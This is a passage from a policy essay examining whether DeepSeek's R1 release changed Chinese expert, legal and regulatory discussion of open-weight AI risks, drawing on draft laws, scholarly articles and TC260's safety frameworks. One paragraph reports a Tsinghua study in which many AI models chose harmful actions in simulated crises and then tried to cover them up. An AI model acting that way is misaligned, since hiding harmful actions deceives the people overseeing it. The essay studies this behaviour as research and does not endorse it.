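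Singer and colleagues call the launch a significant victory for people who had long warned of catastrophic risks. It gave the best-known of them in China a new organisation three weeks after R1, so China was probably not trying to suppress discussion of the dangers.

But plans for the organisation were well advanced before R1. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023. In June 2024, Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese one, and that September Zeng showed the United Nations a slide with a very similar name on it. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai were meanwhile competing for the role. The launch shows that R1 did not stop a project already under way, but it is weaker evidence of whether anyone would have started one afterwards.

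The association also has little power at home. Singer and colleagues find that its main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Some members test models, but the association itself does not seem designed to, and it has no authority to delay a release. Singer and colleagues also wonder whether one member, an industrial research centre under the industry ministry, is there to speak for development and counterbalance members focused on safety.

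The name is telling too. In English, safety comes before development. The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development (发展) first.

Research on dangerous behaviour also continued. In March 2025 a team that included Xu Wei, a deputy of Yao's at Tsinghua, published a study of how AI agents behave in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. Concordia AI reports that the team ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models. Many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up. Those that reasoned better were often riskier, and R1 had just made China famous for reasoning models.

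Public events also continued. Concordia AI hosted a forum on frontier safety at WAIC in July 2024, with Zhang Ya-Qin among the speakers (Concordia AI, 2024), and another a year later. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) describes the conference as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues on frontier safety.

All of this is evidence against a general chill on discussion of AI risk, but it bears less directly on open weights than Fu Ying's remarks do.

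### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to London, now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. On a panel around the opening of the Paris summit, she disagreed about open models with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*.

According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu argued that building AI on open foundations was the most effective way to ensure it did no harm. She said openness gave people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", while the giants' secrecy made people nervous. Bengio replied that open source also left the technology open to criminals. But he conceded that, from a safety point of view, it was easier to spot problems with DeepSeek than with ChatGPT.

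Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (2025) published its own summary, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, and Fu wrote an op-ed, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025). Both attribute the same objection and concession to Bengio. They differ from the BBC's report only in that Fu grants that open source "carries risks" and claims only that in practice it helps people find and fix vulnerabilities sooner. She may have acknowledged the risks on stage and the BBC may have omitted this, or she may have added the point in writing.

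Fu and Bengio disagreed less than it appears. Fu was talking about finding flaws and Bengio about what criminals can do, so both could be right. Bengio's concession doesn't weaken his argument, because a model can be both easy to inspect and easy to abuse.

Fu's argument also relies heavily on a comparison with ordinary software. When a volunteer finds a security flaw in open code, the maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because they want to be safe. But a criminal who has downloaded a model does not want the fix and can keep using the old copy. Her complaint about secretive companies has some merit, but it supports letting independent inspectors examine closed models, which a company can do without publishing anything.

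These arguments were not new. Zhang Hongjiang had said in 2024 that open models are easier to verify. Fu tied the case for openness to China, writing that it fits "the Chinese belief of developing AI to benefit people" and that Chinese companies mostly favour it. Zhao reports in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* that Fu used DeepSeek as her example of a model whose weaknesses collaborators can find more easily.

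Among the expert statements here, this is the best evidence for (Bundling), the claim that people came to take pride in openness. After Paris, a Chinese critic of open weights risked sounding like a foreigner, because a former vice minister had called openness a Chinese belief. Lou Qinjian's press conference in March created a similar risk. The deterrent was probably limited, though. Fu also told the Paris audience that China moves faster than the West "but it's full of problems", and she publicly accepted that open source has risks, which left her colleagues plenty of room to say what those risks are.

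### Openness as a public good

A July report on open-source AI by Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025), which includes a survey of the Chinese open-source community, treats the release of V3 and R1 as a landmark. According to the report, companies had treated AI as a contest and hoarded data and computing power. Rising costs drove most of them out, and the few left advanced the technology behind closed doors. In the report's account, DeepSeek led more and more people to see that competition is not the only law of AI development, and that the alternative is "cooperation beyond competition".

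The introduction poses three questions: what openness contributes to AI, how to respond to its security risks, and how to keep open-source AI sustainable. The second question puts risk near the top of the report, but it assumes that developers will publish. None of the three questions is whether some models should stay unpublished, which the report would need to address before it could call for withholding any. The report therefore counts as support for open-source AI, with risk as a problem to manage along the way.

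In July 2024 several Chinese institutions, with Xue as lead drafter, described AI safety as a global public good in a paper that Shanghai Jiao Tong also published. A year later, the university's report credited Chinese open-source models with giving new momentum to "global public goods". The two ideas are compatible, and different people may have written the two texts, but this change in how the phrase was used is a reasonable place to start looking for a change of emphasis after R1.

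Other Chinese writing after R1 shows a similar pattern. An article on open and closed models, *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨*, praises DeepSeek and repeats the argument that a community quickly finds and repairs flaws. It lists data security, privacy, the difficulty of making money, and ethics and regulation as challenges for open source, but it does not list criminals stripping out a model's safeguards.

In March 2026 Wang Jian, director of Zhejiang Lab and founder of Alibaba's cloud business, told China Daily that China's open approach puts it in a position to make the greatest contribution to AI worldwide. He added that "open weights" is the more accurate name for what people call open source. He gave no warning about risks in the passage where he explained the term.

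In February 2025 Fu presented openness as an aid to safety, but her own centre later treated its dangers as an open question. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy devoted a podcast episode to open models. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, and two guests asked to what extent such models count as global public goods, and what new security risks arise as they grow more powerful and begin to act on their own. If R1 had made the risks of open models off limits, Fu's centre would probably have been one of the last places to discuss them.

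### Following Xue Lan

Xue is the best person to follow across both periods, because he spoke about open source before R1 and stayed prominent in AI safety afterwards.

Before R1 he often warned about AI. He chaired the advisory body that in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. In 2024 he co-authored an article in *Science* that warned of large-scale misuse and an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems. He signed two of the three IDAIS statements that Singer and colleagues count. In March 2024 he also said that open source should be encouraged and that regulators should deal with misuse.

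In February 2025 he presented CnAISDA in Paris. Concordia AI's account of his remarks covers international dialogue and the pooling of Chinese expertise, but not model weights.

In July 2026 he spoke at two events during WAIC. At a Tsinghua forum he presented the consultation draft of a World AI Capacity Index, according to the university's Institute for AI International Governance. On 18 July he spoke about assessing national AI capability at CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including foreign diplomats and officials. The institute's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes discussions of risk assessment, safety standards and mutual recognition of tests.

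That account contains nothing about open weights, even though Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 two days earlier and Xi had praised open source the day before. The closest it comes is Yao's remark that safety depends on "open methodologies", shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. He meant openness about how to test models, which is compatible with keeping the models private.

In 2024 Xue did not warn about publishing weights, and these later records contain no such warning either. He asked for regulation of misuse in 2024, and by 2026 he was talking about measuring capability. His venues included a public panel in Chinese in 2024 and a closed meeting with foreign guests by 2026. There is no sign that he was penalized for speaking, and his standing, if anything, rose.

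Xue already supported open models before R1, so his record is not evidence that R1 turned a critic into a supporter.

His 2024 case for openness rested on a comparison with basic research, and he thought closure suited the stage when research turns into products. By July 2026 Chinese companies were selling access to models close to the frontier, but his reported remarks don't settle whether he thinks the comparison still holds. He may think it does, since companies can still compete on applications built on an open model. He may instead have changed his mind, or found capacity in poorer countries a more pressing subject.

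### Three others

Yao, Fu and Zeng also left traces on both sides of January 2025, though Zeng's later entry records his work and not a statement.

| Person | Before R1 | After R1 | On publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | July 2024: humans face elimination if they do nothing (Singer and colleagues) | July 2026: names misuse, loss of control and cognitive erosion as the main risks (Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance) | No stated position in either entry |
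| Fu Ying | 2019: led work on principles that AI should be secure and controllable (Singer and colleagues) | February 2025: open source carries risks but exposes flaws sooner (Fu) | None before, support after |
| Zeng Yi | September 2024: countries face AI risks they cannot fully anticipate (China Daily) | June 2025: directs a Beijing institute that appears to evaluate Chinese models (Singer and colleagues) | No stated position in either entry |

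Nobody in the table moved from caution about open weights to support for them. Yao did not soften, and his 2026 list of dangers includes misuse, the danger to which open weights are most relevant. Fu is the only one whose position on open weights becomes visible after R1, and it is favourable. But her earlier entry is about AI in general, so we cannot say that R1 changed her view. R1 may only have given foreigners a reason to ask her about open weights.

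### What public statements leave out

The records available in English mostly cover Chinese scientists who attend international meetings, sign joint statements or attract translators' attention. These scientists probably worry about catastrophe more than their colleagues do. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though it was gaining attention in some safety institutions. If the scientists in the English records are more worried than their colleagues, those records overstate Chinese caution both before and after R1. This need not distort the comparison between the two periods, unless translators became more selective after R1, when foreign interest in Chinese AI grew sharply.

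Translation also makes the content less certain. Bit Wise worked from a machine translation, corrected only obvious errors and warned that mistakes probably remained. Where Zhou Zhonghe asked about the dangers of open source, the English translates anquan as "safety/security", so it is unclear what kind of danger he had in mind.

Some of the apparent warmth towards openness after R1 may also come from a change in audience. Fu was speaking in Paris and writing in English while foreign governments were arguing over whether to trust DeepSeek. A former diplomat in that position defends her country's companies, and she might be franker with colleagues in Beijing. Several of the most prominent statements after R1 were made in similar settings, while the best evidence from 2024 includes a panel for a Chinese audience and anonymous interviews.

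Some of the most relevant conversations took place in private. Nobody outside the December 2024 workshop knows who argued for what. If a guest at the July 2026 dialogue had said that Moonshot should not release Kimi K3's weights, the organisers might well have left it out of a press release. Universities also have reasons to be tactful. Singer and colleagues note that the presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. That was also true in 2024, so it cannot by itself explain a later change.

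Changes of subject are the hardest to interpret. The public record looks the same whether an expert avoids open weights because the topic has become awkward or because other work is more interesting. Xue's capacity index is consistent with either explanation. A better test would be to interview Xu and Castro's nineteen Chinese interviewees again, with the same anonymity, and ask whether there is any model whose weights they would keep private and whether they would say so in public.

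## What legal scholars wrote before and after R1

In March 2024 a group of Chinese experts published a draft AI law that would not have applied to free open-source AI. In May 2026 a law professor told a roundtable convened by a division of China's highest court that the most sensitive technology should, in principle, not be open-sourced. If R1 had stopped scholars from urging caution, we would expect the more permissive position to have come second.

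Legal writing is useful here because a lawyer who proposes a rule has to specify who must do what, and when. An exemption is clearly weaker than a duty to test, which is weaker than a ban, whereas two speeches that both call for "safe development" are hard to rank.

### The exemption of March 2024

An official announcement of plans for AI legislation prompted several groups of scholars to write model laws, according to Concordia AI's digest *AI Safety in China*. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was one of these, an unofficial draft of 96 articles. The lead author was Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, and her co-authors included an engineer from CAICT.

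Article 19 commits the state to promoting an open-source ecosystem. It encourages companies to publish source code, hardware designs and application services but does not mention model weights.

Article 90 covers harm from products built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other developers adapt. If the model's provider knows or should know that others are using it illegally and does nothing, the provider shares liability for the damage. The drafters exempt open-source models from this rule.

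Article 95 goes further and takes "free and open-source AI" out of the law entirely, along with scientific research and personal use.

The two exemptions overlap. If Article 95 removed every open-source model from the law, Article 90 would not need to exempt them again. Presumably Article 95 covers only AI that is both open-source and free of charge, while Article 90 also protects a company that publishes a model and charges for it. The drafters don't define "open-source" or "free of charge".

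If this draft had been law in January 2025, R1 would very likely have been exempt, since anyone can download the model for free. A closed model of similar power might not have been. The draft's "critical AI" category includes foundation models above certain levels of computing power, size and use. Their developers would have to assess security risks at least once a year and keep an emergency plan. If such a model caused damage, its provider would be liable unless it could prove it was not at fault. None of these duties would apply to R1's published weights, but DeepSeek's paid service would be a harder case because it is not free. The draft sets no level of capability at which the exemption ends.

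Zhang Linghan and her colleagues do not explain in the text why open models deserve this treatment. One plausible reason is that Article 90 punishes a provider for failing to act, which seems unfair to a company that can do little about misuse once it has published its weights.

Developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. The drafters of 2024 apparently saw this as a reason to excuse developers, while some scholars in 2026 saw it as a reason to stop some releases.

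Article 41 of the draft requires developers to check open-source frameworks for vulnerabilities, which addresses the danger to a company that uses other people's code. The drafters do not mention any danger to the public from a company that publishes a powerful model.

### Zhou Hui and the Model Law

A second group, led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates the first version, from August 2023. About twenty scholars and experts released the second version on 16 April 2024 as part of a government-funded project, according to the University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* (2024). Cheung and Wang point out that neither the legislature nor the cabinet had asked for it. Chinese legislators have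 sometimes relied on such expert drafts and sometimes ignored them.

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) requires a license for AI on a "negative list" and only registration for the rest. The group's own description groups the open-source provisions with those on intellectual property as part of innovative regulation. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) presented them the same way and cited experts who said the new version showed China's efforts to promote innovation. So in April 2024, a state newspaper was already treating open-source provisions as good for Chinese technology.

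Zhou also published an article on the legal governance of open-source AI models in a Shanghai Jiao Tong University journal in 2024. Cheung and Wang cite this article and count him among the experts who have argued for tiered regulation. They don't report that he wanted to ban the publication of any weights, so I would count it as a call for safeguards. Still, the idea of tiers was in print before R1, so it didn't originate with DeepSeek's success or Kimi K3.

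Other legal scholars writing about open source in 2024 had quite different concerns. In *开放创新的知识产权应用机制*, an article on intellectual property and open innovation, Zhang Ping (2024) argued that companies can use open-source licenses to gain control over knowledge. She feared monopoly, for example through tying one product to another or refusing to deal with rivals. Her affiliations included the AI safety and governance centre of Peking University's Institute for AI, which hosted the workshop on open-source risks that December. In the same journal issue, Xu Meiling (2024) opened *软件著作权侵权"开源抗辩"解析*, a study of open-source defences in copyright cases, by calling open source a strong support for "new quality productive forces", an official slogan for growth driven by technology.

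The opening line by Xu Meiling, a lawyer writing about software copyright with no reason to flatter DeepSeek, had already tied open source to the national strategy. This matters for (Bundling) because it shows that the habit of linking the two predates R1, which gave later authors a better example.

Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui also took part in a published symposium on whether China needs an AI law, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024). Its opening section argued that safety and development should carry equal weight. The drafters of the exemptions therefore cared about AI risk, but they seem to have thought that open models were a poor place to begin regulating it.

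### The journals discover DeepSeek

Policy journals quickly published responses to R1. By March 2025, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) had set out recommendations for a Chinese open-source AI ecosystem in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, taking DeepSeek's release as their starting point. In July, Xu Jin and Wang Jue (2025) wrote in *The Evolution of Governance Paradigms in Open-Source AI* that open-source AI, represented by DeepSeek, was breaking technological monopoly and had become an irreversible global trend.

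Neither piece is a legal article, and Xu Jin is a physicist. But the word "irreversible" matters because, if the spread of open models cannot be reversed, a proposal to withhold weights is futile as well as unpatriotic, and an author who accepts that premise has no reason to discuss it. Xu and Wang want ethics and technology to shape each other. They also want governance to move from preset rules, which would include a ban on publishing certain weights, to an order that emerges from practice.

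Their premise conflates past and future releases. Nobody can recall R1, but a company still decides whether to make the next release, and a government could forbid it.

Legal scholars seem to have been more restrained. In the third issue of *Law-Based Society* for 2025, Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin wrote about legal safeguards for "responsible innovation" in open-source AI. Cheung and Wang also cite this article as an argument for tiered regulation. If their reading is right, Zhang, the lead author of the most generous exemption of 2024, was asking for graded duties on open models in the year when praise for DeepSeek was loudest.

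I would not make too much of this apparent change of mind. Seven people wrote the 2024 draft, and she may never have liked the exemption. The draft also sorted AI into grades by importance and potential harm, so tiers were not new to her. At most, she changed by applying them to open source. But her case does not fit well with the idea that R1 made lawyers drop their demands.

The expert draft laws of 2025 give a weaker signal. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reported in April that an updated draft would clarify when developers may use copyrighted works to train open-source foundation models. The draft would also strengthen the safe harbor that limits service providers' liability, and it addressed the risks of AI in medicine and finance. Concordia AI's digest, AI Safety in China, highlighted whistleblower protection and broader ethics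 review in an updated expert draft, perhaps the same one. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, includes what its 30 authors call "risk-calibrated licensing".

Clearer rules on training data help open-source developers, and whistleblower protection helps expose dangerous practices whether a model is open or closed. The drafters added protections in 2025, but none of these main changes concerned the release of weights.

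### Openness as strategy

*From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (June 2026), by Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, centres on DeepSeek. They argue that the rise of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's shows that open-source innovation is a strategic driver of AI development. In their view, choosing open weights helps China spread its technology, defend its security and sovereignty, and make good use of the legal rules. They add that openness offsets the shortage of computing power and helps domestic chips catch up.

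The scholars also see a legal purpose in releasing weights openly. Cheung and Wang report the scholars' argument that US law treats weights uploaded to a platform like Hugging Face as published, so Chinese models can spread around the world in a way that American regulators find hard to block. Zhang Huibin adds that countries which adopt these models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it".

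Critics are alarmed that nobody can stop the spread of open weights once they are released, but Zhang and Xu treat this as a strategic advantage. They are right that it helps China against American regulators, though it would also help criminals against Chinese regulators.

Zhang and Xu mainly criticize open-weight models for departing from the traditional spirit of open source, in both their legal nature and their license terms, so that the name "open source" no longer fits. This concern has little to do with criminal use. They propose legal regulation, shared infrastructure and better governance of the developer community. Cheung and Wang, citing this article, also list Zhang Huibin among the supporters of tiered regulation.

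This text supports (Bundling) better than any other legal text in this record. It treats openness as part of the national achievement and as a weapon in the contest with the United States. An author who thinks this way could easily see any restriction as helping Washington. Yet one of the two authors also wants tiered regulation, so bundling did not prevent discussion of regulation in this case.

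### The Supreme People's Court roundtable

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court convened a roundtable at which speakers discussed open-source AI. Cheung and Wang rely on the court's own account of 24 May. Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three levels of control:

- Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would file with the regulator.
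- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed, or developers would open it only in a limited way and within a strictly controlled scope.

Even the middle level is demanding. Putting frontier models under export controls would in practice require permission before release, because posting weights on a public website sends them abroad. The top level is a call to withhold weights. No scientist or policy adviser quoted from 2023 and 2024 made such a call, and the draft law of March 2024 went in the other direction.

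It is less clear what Chen wants to protect. Export controls and "core technology" are terms a state uses when it fears losing an advantage to its rivals. Suppose a Chinese company finds a much cheaper way to train models and builds one that would not help terrorists. Chen's top tier might keep that model closed because a competitor could learn from it, while a rule concerned only with misuse would let the company release it. Chen's proposal is therefore good evidence that a Chinese professor could publicly oppose some open releases in 2026, but weaker evidence of worry about misuse.

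Gu Lingyun, of Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and Technology, came closer to that worry, warning that once others have modified published weights and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can trace them. At the same roundtable, Gu called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

Gu described openness as a matter of national sovereignty and also described its main danger at the same event, in front of a court. The two remarks are compatible, but they count against the simple story that pride in DeepSeek's success silenced discussion of the risks.

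### A list of forbidden models

Huang Li (2026) goes further than anyone else, in an article on the "uncertainty risk" of open-source large models in *Science and Technology Management Research*. As Cheung and Wang summarize it, Huang wants the government to draw up a negative list for open-sourcing. The list would bar developers from publishing weights that might help someone work out how to synthesize the components of biological or chemical weapons, or that could be used to find system vulnerabilities.

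Huang is clearly concerned with misuse, citing biological and chemical weapons, the standard examples in the international debate, and proposing an outright ban on publication. In Cheung and Wang's account, neither Huang nor Chen appeals to DeepSeek.

The proposal's second criterion is too broad. If "system vulnerabilities" means flaws in other people's software, nearly every strong coding model can find some, and the list would include most of the models China is proud of. If it means flaws in the model itself, the criterion is broader still, because anyone who holds a model's weights can search them for weaknesses. Either way, Huang needs a threshold, such as a test of marginal risk. The first criterion also lacks a threshold, though it would cover fewer models.

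Huang's research had support from a major project of the National Social Science Fund, which is state-funded. Grants come before results, so the funding does not show that officials approved of a ban. But Huang, who had a prestigious state grant, evidently did not think that proposing one was too dangerous.

### The case for no added risk

Not all scholars hardened their positions. In February 2026, Fu Hongyu, Jia Kai and Peng Jingzhi argued in *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究* (a study of the value, risks and governance of open-source AI) that open-sourcing AI has produced no "incremental risk", the Chinese counterpart of marginal risk. They complain that the debate still relies on ways of thinking from traditional open-source software and on a crude opposition between open and closed. They say openness is valuable because it makes technology accessible, and that regulators should stop treating open-source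 AI as something separate and static. They propose instead a flexible framework that balances interests, prevents risks and involves several parties.

Someone named Fu Hongyu also co-wrote the third Model Law. If this is the same person, the group behind "risk-calibrated licensing" includes someone who thinks that openness itself has added no risk. The two positions are compatible, since a regulator can license dangerous models whether or not they are open.

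The claim about incremental risk is the right one to argue about. If Fu, Jia and Peng are correct that open models have added no risk so far, Huang's list would do China a good deal of harm and prevent little. But their claim is weak evidence about a future model that gives real help with a pathogen, which is the kind of model Huang's list is designed for.

Other legal and policy writing of 2026 treats the risks of openness as mostly administrative. *China's Open-source Large AI Models and the Global Digital Divide* (2026) praises DeepSeek for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries through low costs and permissive licenses. The risks it identifies are conflicts over data sovereignty, clashes between intellectual property law and open-source licenses, and fragmented global rules. Its remedies include international rules for data flows and faster legislation on intellectual property.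 Wang Jing (2026), in *Emerging Open Source Ecosystem*, examines the risks of distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Neither work discusses weapons or cyberattacks.

### When were these articles written?

So far I have dated each text by its publication, but a text can be written more than a year before it is published. Han Shuo and Ding Tianqu (2026) wrote about the legal risks users of open models face when they breach a license. Their journal received the article on 26 May 2025 and a revised version on 24 September, and published it on 15 August 2026, nearly fifteen months after the first submission.

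If every journal were that slow, an article published as late as April 2026 could have been submitted before R1 existed. In that case, Fu, Jia and Peng would have written their reassuring article in late 2024, and Huang would have proposed a ban in the first half of 2025, while newspapers were celebrating DeepSeek. The article by Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin would also predate R1, so it could not show how R1 affected Zhang's views.

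But not every journal is that slow. The bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a paper by Long and colleagues within weeks of R1's release, and Xu Jin and Wang Jue's paper came out only 17 days after it was accepted. A mention of DeepSeek also doesn't prove that a paper was drafted after R1, because authors can add one when they revise.

We therefore cannot tell from the journals whether caution weakened in 2025 and strengthened in 2026. If articles published in 2025 showed little concern, that might only be because scholars submitted them in 2024, when few people in China saw powerful open models as an urgent problem. More cautious articles in 2026 might likewise reflect worries from 2025.

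Few of the texts have reliable dates. The draft law of March 2024 was posted directly to a university institute's WeChat account, without going through a journal, and the roundtable speakers gave their views in May 2026. Between the two, the most demanding legal position on open models became much stricter. But two texts by different authors are weak evidence of a trend. Chinese models also improved a great deal over those two years, which could explain the stricter position even if R1 made lawyers somewhat more timid than they would otherwise have been.

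### Who reads law journals?

A good objection to relying on this evidence is that few people outside universities and ministries read *Science and Technology Management Research*. Huang could propose a ban there while newspapers, television and social media carried only praise for open models. Chinese censors may also tolerate in a specialist journal what they would not allow on a popular platform. On this view, we should expect strong proposals by legal scholars even if public debate has narrowed.

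I think the objection is partly right. The articles by Huang, and by Zhang and He, show that specialists could discuss restrictions, but they are poor evidence of what ordinary readers saw. This record also contains no example of a legal scholar calling in a mass newspaper in 2025 for companies to withhold weights.

But it contains no such call from 2024 either. Like Huang, Zhou Hui published his case for governing open models in a university journal. When a state newspaper presented the Model Law to a wider audience, it emphasised innovation. The debate narrowed in the way the objection suggests only if cautious lawyers had a public platform before R1 and lost it afterwards, and I see no sign that they had one.

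Legal scholars also write outside journals. Zhang Linghan has written in People's Daily and Legal Daily, as Concordia AI reports. She argued that China's AI legislation was evolving and had not stalled, because lawmakers could adapt existing laws, such as the road traffic law, instead of passing a single AI law. She evidently has access to People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, but those essays were about the form of legislation, so they do not show whether its editors would accept an article on withholding weights.

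The idea of tiers spread beyond specialist venues, as Yuyuan Tantian's popular account of July 2026 shows. The newsletter Gradient Flow, in *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026), told software developers that the only written basis for talk of restrictions was an unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars. The proposal was very probably Chen's, since its listed options run from light registration to keeping the most capable models in China. By then the commerce ministry was holding closed meetings on the subject, so Chen's idea may have spread because officials had become interested in it.

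A better test of whether views hardened would compare two texts of the same kind. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered expert draft AI laws again on 15 October 2026, and these can be compared clause by clause with the 2024 drafts to see what happened to the exemptions in Articles 90 and 95. If the drafters still exempt open models regardless of capability, Chen and Huang are outliers among Chinese lawyers. If the exemption no longer covers models above some level of danger, the harder line has spread to the people who write model statutes.

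## How government risk frameworks and export rules treated open models

In September 2025, eight months after R1, a standards committee under China's internet regulator warned that open-source foundation models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious code. Officials grew more explicit about the dangers of powerful models while the country was celebrating DeepSeek, the opposite of what (Narrowing) predicts.

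However, official documents are unusual evidence because they record what officials were willing to write down, and a ministry can say things that a journalist or a junior professor would hesitate to publish.

### Two editions of one framework

TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The framework was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, the diplomatic proposal that had called for AI technologies to be available on open-source terms. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the first version's overall structure but sorted the risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European standards project in China.

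The same committee wrote the same kind of document in the same month of two successive years, once before R1 and once after. The newspapers and expert statements don't allow such a close comparison.

Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, give the fullest English analysis of the change in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). They find that version 2.0 focuses much more on open-source models than its predecessor did, and call it "the first authoritative discussion of risks from models with open weights". If they are right, the edition written before R1 contained nothing comparable.

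They draw two risks from the text. The first is that a weakness in an open model can spread to every product that its many developers build on it, and may get worse as it spreads. The second is that criminals can use an open model to build a malicious one.

Only the second is about misuse. Defects that spread are a problem for honest developers, who would switch to a better version of the model.

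In response, TC260 proposes only that the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it is weaker than they suggest because it addresses only the first risk. Assessing how flaws spread does not stop someone from using a model to write malware. In the terms used for experts and lawyers, version 2.0 warns about misuse and makes a weak call for safeguards, and Sheehan and Singer report no call to withhold weights.

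Another countermeasure matters for open models, although TC260 seems to have had AI in general in mind. TC260 warns that "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it asks developers to exclude sensitive data in these fields from training. This is one of the few safeguards that might still work after a model's weights are published, because teaching a model knowledge it never had takes more work than removing its refusals through fine-tuning. The protection is incomplete, however, because TC260's warning partly concerns systems that look up documents while they answer, and these can find information that was excluded from training.

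The other concerns loss of control. For extreme situations, the drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control", which would not work on published weights. A developer who took this recommendation literally would have a reason to keep the most dangerous models closed, though Sheehan and Singer do not say that anyone at TC260 drew that conclusion.

Version 2.0 of TC260's framework covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer treat their order of priority as an open question. They expect control of politically sensitive content, which has driven China's binding AI rules so far, to remain the top priority. The new grading system is based on an AI system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its application, but not on whether its weights are public. A regulator who applied it as written could give an open model and a closed model the same grade if they had similar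 abilities and uses.

### Why the second edition matters so much

The September 2025 edition of the framework was harsher on open models than the September 2024 edition. If R1 had made it awkward for everyone to connect openness with danger, the later edition should have been gentler. Of the documents in this record, it is the strongest evidence against a simple narrowing of the debate, and the circumstances of its release strengthen that evidence.

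TC260 seems to have written its framework mainly for readers in China. Some of the warmest statements about openness after R1 were aimed at foreigners, so one might suspect that the framework's warnings were too. Sheehan and Singer note that although the committee published an official English translation, it released the framework during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. It could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly, where China instead presented a plan for spreading AI.

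The committee released the document together with the national computer emergency centre, and the acknowledgments name leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei. Alibaba has an obvious interest in open release because its Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight models in the world, yet it is acknowledged in a text that says criminals can exploit openly released models. Its representatives may have objected to that passage, but a collective document would not show their disagreement.

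Sheehan and Singer attribute the new attention to the rapid spread of open models from Chinese developers. DeepSeek was the most famous of these developers, so its success probably gave officials more to worry about. On this account, R1 changed the official discussion by giving politicians more reason to praise openness and technical bodies more reason to examine it.

However, the framework is not binding. China could turn it into standards quickly, as it did with parts of the first edition. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading, but that standard need not cover open weights. Sheehan and Singer also judge that China still gives development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

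The passage might also have been stronger without R1, since it offers only one thin countermeasure after a year of rapid progress in open models. Perhaps somebody argued for a firmer one and lost because DeepSeek was so popular. Nothing in Sheehan and Singer's article suggests this, but a finished text rarely shows the proposals its drafters rejected.

The framework shows that the danger was not a taboo subject among those who set standards, but it doesn't show how freely people outside TC260 could raise it. It may also have made the subject safer for others to raise, since a scholar who repeats a warning from the regulator's own committee is hard to accuse of disloyalty.

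The December 2025 issue of AI Safety in China summarised an essay from that autumn by Xiao Xi, dean of international and public affairs at Jilin University. She warned that AI models could make dangerous biological materials easier to obtain and reconstruct, especially models fine-tuned to remove their safety training. Her warning is close to the standard one about open weights. She proposed international remedies centred on the United Nations, and the summary mentions no proposal to keep weights private.

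TC260's text is probably closer to the government's thinking than such essays. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the newsletter Geopolitechs wrote that Chinese academics were still debating AI governance intensely but seemed to have limited influence on policy. The internet regulator had not rushed to issue new binding rules, and kept its influence through TC260's annual updates.

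The committee released version 3.0 in September 2026, shortly before Xi met President Trump, and Concordia AI covered it in a brief. An important question is whether version 3.0 requires developers to act on the warning about criminals, for example by running a test before they publish weights. But even if it is much stricter, it would be weaker evidence about R1's effect than version 2.0. By September 2026 the commerce ministry had been discussing limits on open release with companies for months, so anyone who warned about open release was following the government's lead. That was not the case when version 2.0 came out in September 2025.

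### Tests of fifteen open coding models

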